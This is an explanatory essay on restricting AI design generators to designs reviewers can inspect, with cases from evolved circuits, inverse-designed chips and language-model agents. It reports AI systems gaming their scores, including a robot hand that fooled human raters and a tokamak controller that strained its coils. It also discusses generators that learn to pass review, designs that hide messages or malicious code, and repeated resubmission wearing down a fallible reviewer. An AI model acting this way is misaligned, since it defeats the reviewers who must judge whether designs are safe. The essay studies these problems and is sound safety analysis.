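# Restricting AI design generators to inspectable and conventional designs

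## Why a reviewer may be unable to check a machine-made design

A design generator is an AI system or search program that proposes designs for a stated purpose. Engineers and scientists use them to design circuits, molecules, optical devices, structures and software. Some of the designs work well although nobody can fully explain how, which is a problem for whoever must decide whether they are safe to build. One response is to restrict the generator to designs that people can follow, or to kinds of design they have long experience with. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces performance, how much it helps the reviewer, and whether anyone would keep to the restriction while rivals did not.

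### How a generator works

For example, a city might use a generator to design a footbridge. Its engineers write a specification that sets the span, the crowd the deck must carry and the flood level it must clear. They also choose a score, such as the weight of steel, with lighter bridges scoring higher. The generator produces a candidate, checks it against the specification in simulation and computes its score. It then alters the candidate and tries again, many thousands of times, keeping what scores well, and returns the best bridge it found.

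The program's design space is the set of bridges it is able or allowed to propose. A restriction is a rule, penalty or parts list that narrows this space. For example, the city might accept only trusses made of standard steel sections. The reviewer is the person or body that must judge the design safe before anyone builds it.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search of this kind for instruments that sense tiny stretchings of space by comparing laser beams. One laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beamsplitters can be arranged in 3,000 layouts. With ten optical elements there are more than 100 million, each with its own continuous settings, such as how much light a mirror lets through. Nobody can go through these one at a time, so the physicists built a template, a grid of beamsplitters and mirrors with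 up to 187 adjustable numbers in its three-by-three version. Some settings make an element fully transparent, so changing the numbers can also change the layout. The physicists scored designs by their sensitivity over a chosen band of frequencies. Starting from a pool of thousands of settings, the program ran a thousand local searches in parallel and deleted elements that had no effect on sensitivity. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat the human baseline, a planned next-generation detector whose settings the physicists had first optimized to keep the comparison fair.

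Adhikari later said, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team needed months to work out why one effective design worked. Physicists can take that long, and nobody is injured if a detector performs poorly. A reviewer of a bridge or a drug may have less time, and a failure could injure people.

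### What the score leaves out

A design that meets the specification and scores higher than every alternative still needs a reviewer, because the score covers only what somebody wrote down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this. A designer's true preferences over outcomes, r*, are too complex to specify exactly, so the system optimizes a proxy, r̂, that only approximates them. For example, the weight of steel is a proxy for the quality of a bridge, but it doesn't measure whether the deck will sway in step with the people walking on it or whether a painter can reach every joint.

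Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people easily forget to state such preferences because the world already satisfies them. The joints on existing bridges are within reach, for example, so nobody thinks to ask for reachable joints.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that an objective covering only one aspect of the surroundings implies indifference to the rest, so an optimizer may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. For example, a search that is scored on saving steel but not on keeping joints accessible will seal off a joint to save two grams.

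*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes a case of this on a real machine. Researchers working with the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The network astonished the physicists by holding the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. No engineer would have used the coils that way, so no one had thought to forbid it. The physicists asked the researchers never to run that strategy again, so the researchers removed those coils from the network's options and retrained it. The new controller worked without the strain, but the fix depended on people who knew what each coil was for. Although this network was operating a machine rather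 than designing one, a design optimizer can fail in the same way, by using whatever its specification leaves open.

A longer specification helps only up to a point. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) describe "latent requirements" that seem obvious to people but are hard to express, and they expect any list of constraints to be incomplete. Testing the finished design also helps, but only with problems that somebody thought to test for. Göpfert and colleagues want both testing and human understanding because they think either one alone leads to errors.

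### When the reviewer's approval is good evidence

If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a design, how much confidence that justifies depends partly on what information about reviewers the generator contains. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this argument in early 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine that the owners of an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better, want it to design a new city's mass transit system. The owners first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities. The plans look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The owners must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

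Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much a reviewer can trust a good-looking plan depends on whether the system that made it was the product of "human modelling", such as training on a model of what people approve. What people want and what looks good to them on inspection mostly overlap, but they are different targets. A system that has learned the second target can produce bad plans that look good. One that has learned only about transit can't gain approval this way, so when its plan looks good, that is better evidence that the plan is good.

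Invented numbers make the size of the effect clearer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a design is good given that it passes review is

P(good | passes) = P(passes | good) P(good) / [P(passes | good) P(good) + P(passes | bad) P(bad)].

Suppose half of all proposed designs are good, and a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the generator contains an accurate model of the reviewer, and 80% of its bad designs pass as a result. Although the reviewer is just as careful as before, a design that passes now has only about a 53% chance of being good, compared with 50% without any review.

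Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test, where a pupil who has studied only past papers may score well but know little. They concede that leaving people out of the system does not completely remove the problem. If the reviewer rejects a flawed plan and the engineers adjust the system and resubmit, the process drifts towards plans whose flaws the reviewer misses. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts once per resubmission, not at every step of the search.

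Examples of the stronger pressure are easy to find. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched clips of a robot hand and judged how well it grasped objects, and their judgements were used to train it. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

Rohin Shah raised the main objection to keeping human models out of AI systems in a conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. If people oversee how a system reasons, the system is likely to learn about them, so a ban on human models also rules out a kind of oversight that might add a great deal of safety. Shah also thinks that what a system learns depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback, so a system that works on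 physics will mostly learn physics. His and Garrabrant's views are close on this point, and Shah favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

In practice, the strength of the independent-audit argument for a design generator depends on what the generator learned from. The interferometer search used only the equations of optics, so its designs could hardly have been aimed at a reviewer's blind spots. A generator built on a large language model has learned from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant single out training on human text as a likely way for a system to acquire human models. The argument is therefore much weaker for that kind of generator.

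Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal called "STEM AI" that relies heavily on this argument. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a model should be far less able to trick the people who check its work. Hubinger sees gaps in the plan; for example, the model might build other models that do reason about the outside world.

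A generator that contains no information about people also lacks information about their health, so its designs may well include more harms for the reviewer to catch, even though they are not fitted to the reviewer's blind spots. Göpfert and colleagues give the example of a rain jacket. Considered purely as a technical problem, a coating of toxic "forever chemicals" is tempting because it improves performance, but an engineer refrains because of what the chemicals do to people and the environment.

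### Inspectable designs and conventional designs

A reviewer can catch a harm by following how a design works or by recognizing what kind of design it is. The first depends on the design being inspectable, which means a competent person can trace how it works from its parts. The second depends on it being conventional, which means it is built from forms and parts that the field already knows from experience. An ordinary truss footbridge is both, since an engineer can calculate the force in every bar and many such bridges are already standing.

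FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, produced designs that were inspectable and quite unconventional. A language model writes short programs, and an automatic evaluator scores what they produce. The researchers applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and it found previously unknown solutions. Dharna and colleagues recount that mathematicians could read and learn from these solutions because they came as code. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) reports the same advantage for laboratory set-ups, where a language that both machines and people can read makes new designs much easier to understand.

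Large language models are conventional but not inspectable. Their mathematics is well known and the field has built a great many of them, but Göpfert and colleagues note that they are too large and complex for anyone to make their inner workings fully transparent. Some designs, including some circuits produced by evolutionary search, are neither inspectable nor conventional. Lalanne and Miller (2026) discuss another example in *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design*: devices that steer light with very fine structures, where free-form optimization yields "Swiss-cheese" patterns of material and holes. They ask whether these patterns tolerate manufacturing imperfections, which is not yet well understood.

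Inspectability and conventionality give a reviewer different kinds of evidence. Tracing how an inspectable design works can reveal a hazard that nobody has met before. The track record of earlier, similar designs can reassure a reviewer who understands little of how a conventional design works, but only about the conditions those earlier designs faced.

### What a restriction costs

Let f be the score, with higher values better. Then

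performance cost = f(best design overall) − f(best permitted design).

This number is never negative for an ideal search, one that always finds the best design in its space. Every permitted design also belongs to the full space, so the best design overall scores at least as high as the best permitted one.

Real searches fall short of the best design in the space they search, by e₁ for the full space and e₂ for the permitted part. The measured performance loss from the restriction is therefore the true loss minus (e₁ − e₂). A smaller space is often easier to search, which makes e₂ smaller than e₁. If e₁ − e₂ exceeds the true loss, the measured loss is negative and the restricted generator produces the better design.

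Researchers using FunSearch noticed that one of its programs treated certain points alike, which suggested a hidden symmetry. They then restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and, as Dharna and colleagues report, quickly found much larger ones, which led to the largest improvement in the cap set lower bound in 20 years. The restriction was a good one because it came from reading earlier results, an advantage an arbitrary rule would lack.

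*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search for models of neural activity in a simulated zebrafish larva. The unconstrained search returned models that predicted by statistical shortcuts, but it recovered the true mechanism when given the wiring diagram. The shortcut models may have predicted well, so the diagram may have improved something the score did not measure.

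Lalanne and Miller compare two designs for a light-scattering device for augmented-reality displays. The free-form design worked over incoming angles of ±12 degrees. A simple design with two parameters worked over ±45 degrees in the same narrow band of wavelengths, but it let through more unwanted background scattering and scored worse on the numerical objective. Its designers understood where the background came from and added an anti-reflection coating, which made the simple design better on every measure. Understanding the design helped them improve it, but the comparison does not cleanly measure how much performance is lost by choosing a simple design, because the first free-form search did not have the extra coating layer.

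### Three forms of restriction

A restriction can forbid certain designs, penalize them, or require the generator to build from an approved parts list. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) surveys how search programs handle limits of any kind, and its categories fit these forms fairly well.

The bluntest way to enforce a design rule is what specialists call the death penalty, in which the program discards every candidate that breaks the rule. This is simple, but the search gets no information from the discarded designs and wastes many evaluations. A milder penalty worsens the score of a rule-breaking design by an amount that someone has to choose, and if the amount is badly chosen, the search can still finish on designs that break the rule. Other methods, such as a parts list, generate only permitted candidates.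 Designers can combine these methods. Krenn and colleagues narrowed the search space to keep each component within feasible limits, and penalized designs that sent too much laser power through the optics.

A design made only of standard parts can still be hard to understand, because a parts list doesn't restrict how the parts are arranged. In 2014 Krenn gave an earlier program a set of optical elements from the laboratory and had it search for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. With two crystals, each able to make a pair of photons linked across three possible states, Krenn took 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions to be the absolute limit. A week later the program had found a set-up with ten. Dharna and colleagues explain that the arrangement left it undetermined which crystal had produced the photons, and this supplied the extra dimension. Although every part was standard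 laboratory equipment, Krenn and the physicist Anton Zeilinger needed several days of discussion to understand how the set-up worked.

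## What designs look like when the search is unrestricted

The most closely studied design from an unrestricted search is a small electronic circuit from the mid-1990s. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how a program at the University of Sussex evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The program altered candidate circuits at random, tested each one on the real chip and bred new circuits from those that scored best, whether or not an engineer could make sense of them.

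### Thompson's tone circuit

The chip was a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Eighteen bits set what each cell did and where its signals went, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are about 10^542 such strings, and none could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

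Thompson's circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the input, but Thompson's had no clock and no timing components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 millisecond and every 0.1 milliseconds, respectively. The hundred cells therefore had to produce a response on a timescale about 100,000 times slower than their own. Many people thought this would be impossible.

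The program began with 50 random strings. For each one it wired up the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output. Apart from two scaling constants, the score was

score = |average output during 1 kHz bursts − average output during 10 kHz bursts|.

The constants were needed because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. Without the constants, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a little credit, and the search never got past such circuits. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of the current strings. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to be parents, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 mutations.

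The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

A second program identified the cells that mattered by fixing cells at constant values, one after another, and leaving each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one of them stopped the circuit from working properly, although the result of that cell's function was not sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.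 A reviewer working from the circuit diagram would have concluded that they did nothing.

The circuit was also fragile. Its timing depended entirely on physical properties of the chip, such as capacitance, that change with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the run, but at 43°C and at 23.5°C the output wavered for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there.

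Modern chips still differ enough to cause this problem. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. A design that depends on details that vary like this may pass every test on one chip and fail on another. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerated these variations would score well.

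The original chip was discontinued long ago, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on a current one.

### Why human designers restrict themselves

No engineer could have designed this circuit on paper. Thompson explains that doing so would mean solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at every stage of the design. Engineers avoid this by splitting a system into parts small enough to understand and limiting how the parts interact. They then do the same at higher levels, treating each group of parts as a single part.

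Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, add that a designer's simplified model restricts what the designer can build. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, but real transistors pass through states in between. To keep the model accurate, the designer has to prevent those states from affecting the result, usually with a clock that makes each part wait until the others have settled. The evolutionary program didn't need this restriction, because it measured what each circuit did instead of relying on a model.

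Engineers rely on the same restrictions to design circuits and to check each other's work. A generator that can design without them will tend to produce circuits that are hard to check, unless someone imposes the restrictions for the reviewer's sake.

It is less clear how much the freedom improved performance. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, but he conceded that a "genius" designer might prove this wrong, and the experiment included no human design for comparison. *Explorations in design space* describes a more direct test, in which the search evolved a robot controller with and without the usual design constraints. Without them, the search used extra capabilities of the hardware. Thompson and colleagues describe an evolved controller that steered a real robot away from walls using 32 bits of memory and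 a few other components. It tolerated a fault in any single bit of that memory, so unrestricted search does not always produce fragile designs.

### What later analysis could establish

Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the tone circuit worked. They probed its internal signals, tracked its power consumption, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips and searched its ancestors for the first one that responded to frequency at all.

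Their most useful finding was that the circuit returns to the same logical state during the half of each cycle when the input is high. Its many feedback loops could in principle keep a disturbance going indefinitely. But within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, a cascade of logic functions breaks the loops in two of the circuit's three parts, and every gate in those two parts settles to a fixed value. The third part just holds the output steady.

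A test lasting a few seconds could not show that the tone circuit would keep working, because even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such a change was highly unlikely because the input resets the circuit thousands of times a second. They also largely explained how cells with no path to the output could affect the circuit. These cells lie on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays on those routes in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells.

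Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the circuit measured time. It responded to the length of each high pulse, which was 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, and it set its output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. They found no activity in the circuit during the pulse. Power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector for very brief signals picked up nothing. Neither the simulation nor the version built from separate chips could distinguish the tones. Thompson and Layzell guessed that an unidentified capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

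### The case for searching freely and analysing afterwards

Thompson and Layzell used this result to argue for unrestricted search. They acknowledged that a restricted search has fewer possible designs to explore and finds designs that people can analyse with established methods.

Their first reply was that the larger space may contain better designs, and that these may also be easier for a search to find. An evolutionary program improves a design through many small changes, each of which must be at least harmless. Engineers plan conventional designs from the top down, and there is no reason to expect such designs to be easy to improve in small steps. Restricting a program to them could rule out the intermediate steps that lead to good designs. If so, the usual assumption that a smaller space is easier to search would sometimes be wrong.

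They also pointed out that automated design is most valuable where conventional methods struggle, and that conventional forms are the least reliable guide there. Engineers who hope to learn from the results have to allow designs they don't expect.

Safety may not require a full explanation of how a circuit works. A reviewer who cannot inspect an evolved circuit can still ask specific questions about it, such as whether it will behave consistently for years. Thompson and Layzell answered that question without knowing the timing mechanism. Where doubts remain, engineers can put the circuit inside a simpler system that detects failures and resets the circuit, and they may be able to formally verify that system.

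This is a serious alternative to restriction, and the tone circuit shows that it can work. But its success depended partly on luck, because the evolved design happened to reset regularly without anyone having asked the program for that. A circuit whose loops kept running through the whole cycle would have been much harder to verify. The reviewers also knew which hazard to look for, and they put a great deal of work into a circuit of 32 cells. Requiring a regular reset from the start would have given the same assurance for every design, though performance might have suffered.

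### Wireless chips that look random

More recent searches have produced hardware that competes with the best human designs. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, working with researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, uses deep learning to design chips for wireless communication. Their method starts with the desired behaviour and searches among almost arbitrary patterns of metal, whereas engineers normally tune a familiar layout.

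*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) gives results for one power amplifier, the component that boosts a signal before transmission. Its output stage contains a flat metal pattern that looks arbitrary. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide range, with a maximum output of about 47 to 89 milliwatts and an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. Discussing the group's later work with The Engineer, Sengupta said of such structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Sengupta also said the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct.

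*Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, describes a related method from the University of Southern California (USC). The method divides several layers of a chip into small squares and starts from a simple pattern. A program flips a few squares at random, simulates the result and keeps the change if performance improves. With three metal layers and two layers of vertical connections, each position has 13 valid arrangements, so a grid with 88 independent positions allows 13^88, or about 10^98, layouts. The program needed only 250 to 500 simulations, taking 6 to 10 hours, to produce devices that combine the power of two amplifiers. In simulation, these devices beat earlier ones on loss, bandwidth and area.

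Filters designed in the same way performed about as well as many leading designs, but did not beat the best traditional ones. Chenna and Hashemi had not fully optimized them, so these results are weak evidence of how good such filters could be. But they do show that an unrestricted search with a limited budget can produce a worse design than a good conventional one.

In *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), Chenna says the researchers can't explain why the shapes it generates work. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain it either. The search proposes only layouts that existing factories can make, but none of its restrictions are meant to help people understand the result.

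Opacity can be an advantage to a company. Chenna and Hashemi ran the same search twice and got two filters that looked different but performed almost identically. They suggest that a company could give each customer a different version to trace leaks. A counterfeiter who did not understand the layout would also struggle to disguise a copy. A company that uses its designs this way has a reason to resist a rule requiring inspectable ones.

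### What "cannot understand" means when the physics can be simulated

Engineers understand the physics of these chips well. Maxwell's equations describe how electric and magnetic fields behave around any pattern of metal, and software can solve them for a particular layout. Chenna and Hashemi made several of their devices, and the measurements closely matched the simulations.

Engineers can't say what any one part of the pattern contributes, or predict what a change would do without running the simulation again. The layouts are therefore not inspectable, even though simulation can predict their behavior. Thompson's circuit was harder to deal with because simulation failed to reproduce its behavior.

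Simulations, like scores, cover only what someone thought to include. The USC power combiners are a mild example. Their score measured how well signals passed through but not how well the two inputs were isolated from each other, and isolation in the finished designs fell short over part of the frequency range. Chenna and Hashemi note that this doesn't matter in many amplifiers. A reviewer could also easily find the shortfall, because isolation is a standard quantity.

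The effect of manufacturing variation has also not been tested statistically, which would require measurements of thousands of devices or specially written simulation software. Chenna and Hashemi expect the layouts to be about as robust as conventional ones, because the squares are several micrometres wide and typical printing errors are only tens of nanometres.

Engineers can check some safety properties without understanding how a design works. For example, they have standard tests for whether an amplifier will start to oscillate by itself. *MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers* reports an algorithmically designed amplifier that was unconditionally stable, which means that no ordinary passive component attached to its input or output would make it oscillate.

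The value of a prediction also depends on what produced it. To save time, the Princeton group's search replaced the full simulation with a neural network trained to imitate it. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes a generator that produces layouts in seconds. Their average error against the target is 0.77 decibels, as calculated by a fast approximate model, although the researchers also built two of the designs. A reviewer would want a full simulation or a measurement before relying on that figure. The generator can also propose designs far faster than anyone can study them as Thompson and Layzell did.

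### How often AI agents leave known methods

All of these searches improved designs by testing them against a score or a physical model. Agents built on large language models have learned from human work, and their designs tend to be much more conventional. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more conventional they are in *When AI Designs AI*. They gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting the weather, and ran each agent on each task with and without a set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 runs. Each run allowed up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and up to ten attempts.

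For each task, the researchers broke published human methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ. A distance of zero from the nearest human method means the agent reproduced a known design, apart from small details such as numerical settings. A method counts as outside the human design space only if the existing modules cannot describe it.

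Only 23 of the agents' methods (3.2%) fell outside the range of human designs. Another 45.3% matched a human design exactly, and 28.4% differed from one in a single module. The agents looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of the 60 runs where they could search the internet, so Yang and colleagues think they relied mainly on what they had learned in training.

Staying close to human methods did not seem to limit the agents' results. Ten of the 72 runs matched or beat the best human result, and all ten used methods from inside the human space. None of the 23 methods from outside that space reached the top quarter of results for its task. However, the best weather forecasts, which beat the human record, came from a method that differed from the most similar human method in three modules.

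These figures give a rough idea of what might be lost by restricting agents to conventional designs. A rule against leaving the human design space would have removed about 3% of the methods and none of the best. A rule allowing only exact human designs would have removed more than half, including the record-breaking weather method. The actual loss could be larger, because a poor design that a rule removes might have led to a good one later. The agents also used models that have since been surpassed, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and stronger models with more time may depart further from human designs.

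The way an agent searches also seems to affect how conventional its designs are. The agent MLEvolve used the same GPT-5.5 model as OpenAI's Codex, but 57.2% of its methods differed from every human method in at least three modules. For Codex and the other four agents, between 68.1% and 98.8% of methods differed from the closest human method in at most one module. MLEvolve had the worst average results of the six. Still, the comparison suggests that developers could make a language-model generator's designs much less conventional by changing the search procedure around the model, without training a new one.

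Even the conventional methods were not necessarily easy to inspect. In all ten runs that matched or beat the human record, the best method was an ensemble, a standard technique that combines the predictions of several models. A reviewer who wants to trace an ensemble has to follow several models.

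## Proposals to restrict AI design generators

None of the searches described so far had to produce designs that people could understand. Engineers, AI safety researchers and chip designers have suggested ways to make AI-made designs easier to check. Most of these proposals would restrict either the designs or the generator.

### What each proposal restricts

Göpfert and colleagues make the most direct proposal, a principle of "explainable design" that requires the engineers responsible for a product to understand it well enough to judge its safety. The principle applies only to the product, so an opaque AI system may design a pump as long as the engineers can understand how the pump works.

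Under a companion principle, "constrained design", engineers define the task, its requirements and its objectives narrowly and check that the result complies. This leaves less room for errors and for tampering by anyone who has manipulated the generator. Göpfert and colleagues also want designs to contain no unnecessary features, because a feature that doesn't serve the objective may have a harmful secondary function. For example, an unrequested radio link in a pump controller might let an outsider shut the pump down.

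It can be hard to tell which features are unnecessary. Some cells in Thompson's tone circuit looked useless on the diagram, but the circuit worked worse without them. Engineers can remove a part and measure the effect, as the interferometer search did automatically, but what counts as unnecessary then depends on the score. If a footbridge is scored on its weight of steel, an inspection hatch would count as unnecessary unless someone had listed inspection as a requirement. Göpfert and colleagues warn that pursuing optimal designs can do harm when the objective is a misleading proxy. They expect any list of constraints to have gaps, so they leave engineers to judge each design in its wider setting.

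For software, developers can restrict the language the generator writes in. In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon, of the French organization Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed "constructability" as a way to build AI systems. A powerful coding model would write a new system in ordinary, readable code, with small neural networks only where plain code couldn't do the job. It would submit each addition as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can accept or reject. Developers would then release the code but keep the coding model in the laboratory.

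*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for business software, known as Compiled AI. A language model writes the code once, the code is checked for security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and it then runs without the model. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) proposes a more general rule that people may use opaque AI to explore, as long as their final deliverable does not depend on it.

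Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only design devices and must supply each one with a theory of how it works. The theory must predict the device's output for any input and be simple enough for people to reason with. Worden illustrates the need for a theory with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table of unknown origin. A table for every pair of whole numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries, so 120 passed tests would check about one entry in 830,000 and provide no evidence about the others. An ordinary multiplication program has a short theory that covers every pair, and 120 passed tests would support the whole theory.

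Worden tried the idea on several online AI services, asking each for a program that computes the area of a circle and an explanation of why it works. The circle crosses the x-axis at a and b, and crosses the y-axis at c. Its centre (X, Y) lies midway between a and b, so X = (a + b)/2. The centre is also equally far from (a, 0) and (0, c), so

Y² + (a − b)²/4 = X² + (Y − c)².

This gives Y = (c² + ab)/(2c) and an area of π[Y² + (a − b)²/4]. A reviewer can try the formula on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, where a = −1, b = 1 and c = 1, and get π. The formula also shows that the program divides by zero when c is 0, which random tests could easily miss. Most of the services answered correctly, but some programs were wrong and some explanations did not match their programs.

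Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) mainly restricts the parts of the generator. It describes a highly capable engineering system in which one component discusses requirements with the user and another turns them into a formal specification. Design generators propose candidates, separate evaluators test them in simulation, and an explainer presents the results in terms the user can follow. A curator stores good new designs in a catalogue, so the system can improve even if its generators retain no information between tasks.

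Each component would start as a learning system compressed to its shortest possible description (its "minimum description length", or MDL) and then learn only its own specialty. A component that designs engines would need no knowledge of language or politics. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument implies that a reviewer's approval would then be better evidence, because the generator would know little about reviewers. Drexler warns that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, since safe components can combine into a risky system.

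Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, explain why restrictions might be necessary for chips. The group includes chip designers at Meta and researchers at New York University and Stanford. If developers reward an agent only for chips that work correctly, run fast and use little power and area, the agent has no reason to follow patterns that people recognize. Lee and colleagues also see benefits in looser constraints, because the agent might find circuits no engineer would have thought of. Rather than propose a restriction, they want designers to get better at writing checks that catch new kinds of failure and at explaining unfamiliar designs.

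The proposals also differ in who checks a design, what happens if it fails and what their proponents say about performance:

| Proposal | Who checks | What happens to a design that fails | Stated performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göpfert and colleagues: explainable and constrained design | Accountable engineers, with testing | Not specified | No estimate |
| Segerie and Gédéon: constructability | AI reviewers, automatic tests and people | Reviewers refuse the change | 76% accuracy against 92% in a prototype |
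| Worden: Engineer AI | A proof checker that contains no AI, with testing | The generator tries again | No estimate |
| Drexler: modular engineering system | Separate evaluators, then the user | Another design cycle | No estimate |
| Lee and colleagues: better checks and explanations | Chip designers | Not specified | Constraints may rule out better designs; no estimate |

### Who checks the designs

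Göpfert and colleagues want to keep task-setting, designing and checking separate. A generator should have no authority over the requirements or the tests, because it could make a bad design pass by editing them. They also want to stop designs from carrying hidden messages, such as instructions in a part name or an engraving that change how another AI system behaves. Lee and colleagues report that chip designers already break the separation between designing and checking, in many cases by using AI to produce both a design and its tests.

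Lee and colleagues also recommend rewarding agents for passing the chip industry's existing checks, such as proofs that two versions of a circuit behave identically. This works well when a check is exact, but if a set of tests is incomplete, the reviewer also needs tests that were not used for the reward.

Constructability relies heavily on AI reviewers because there may be too much code for people to read. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, so a second model's approval may add less evidence than it seems to. The same problem affects the plan in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where competing models propose and criticize options and people choose among them.

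One reader of the constructability proposal raised a more serious objection, citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Such code can pass for an honest mistake, so a reviewer has to catch every bug to catch all of it. The reader suggested strict coding rules as a possible remedy. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect deep deception by the model, which leaves this objection largely unanswered.

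Worden's proof checker avoids some of these problems, because verifying a proof is much easier than finding one and ordinary software can do it reliably. But as Tan points out, a checker can be sound while the formal statement it works from omits part of what the engineers wanted. Worden accepts that proving a device safe requires a model of the world it will enter, including its people, and regards building that model as an unsolved research problem.

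Physical designs are often hard for software to check. *Engineering as Code* (2026) argues that today's design files mix what a part does with its shape and position. A program checking a building's fire safety may have to infer which rooms form a fire compartment, and it can get this wrong.

It is also hard to check whether people can understand a design. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes one test. An AI agent builds a neural network meant to be understandable, while a second agent judges each change. A model then describes the finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session tries to rebuild it from only the description and the task. A successful rebuild shows that the design has a short description that an AI system can use, but it is weaker evidence that a person could understand the design.

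Explanations can make a reviewer worse at catching mistakes. Tan cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations from an AI system. This is a problem for proposals that attach an explanation to an opaque design. If the design is inspectable, the reviewer can check the explanation against it.

### What happens to a design that fails

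Worden would have the checker keep rejecting proofs until the AI system produces a correct one. That is reasonable for a sound proof checker, which never accepts a false proof however many it receives. Applied to a fallible reviewer, the same procedure is risky. If each bad design has an independent chance q of slipping through, the chance that at least one of n bad designs passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

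If review wrongly approves 1% of bad designs, for example, a generator that produces only bad designs has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved within 100 attempts. None of the proposals limits resubmissions.

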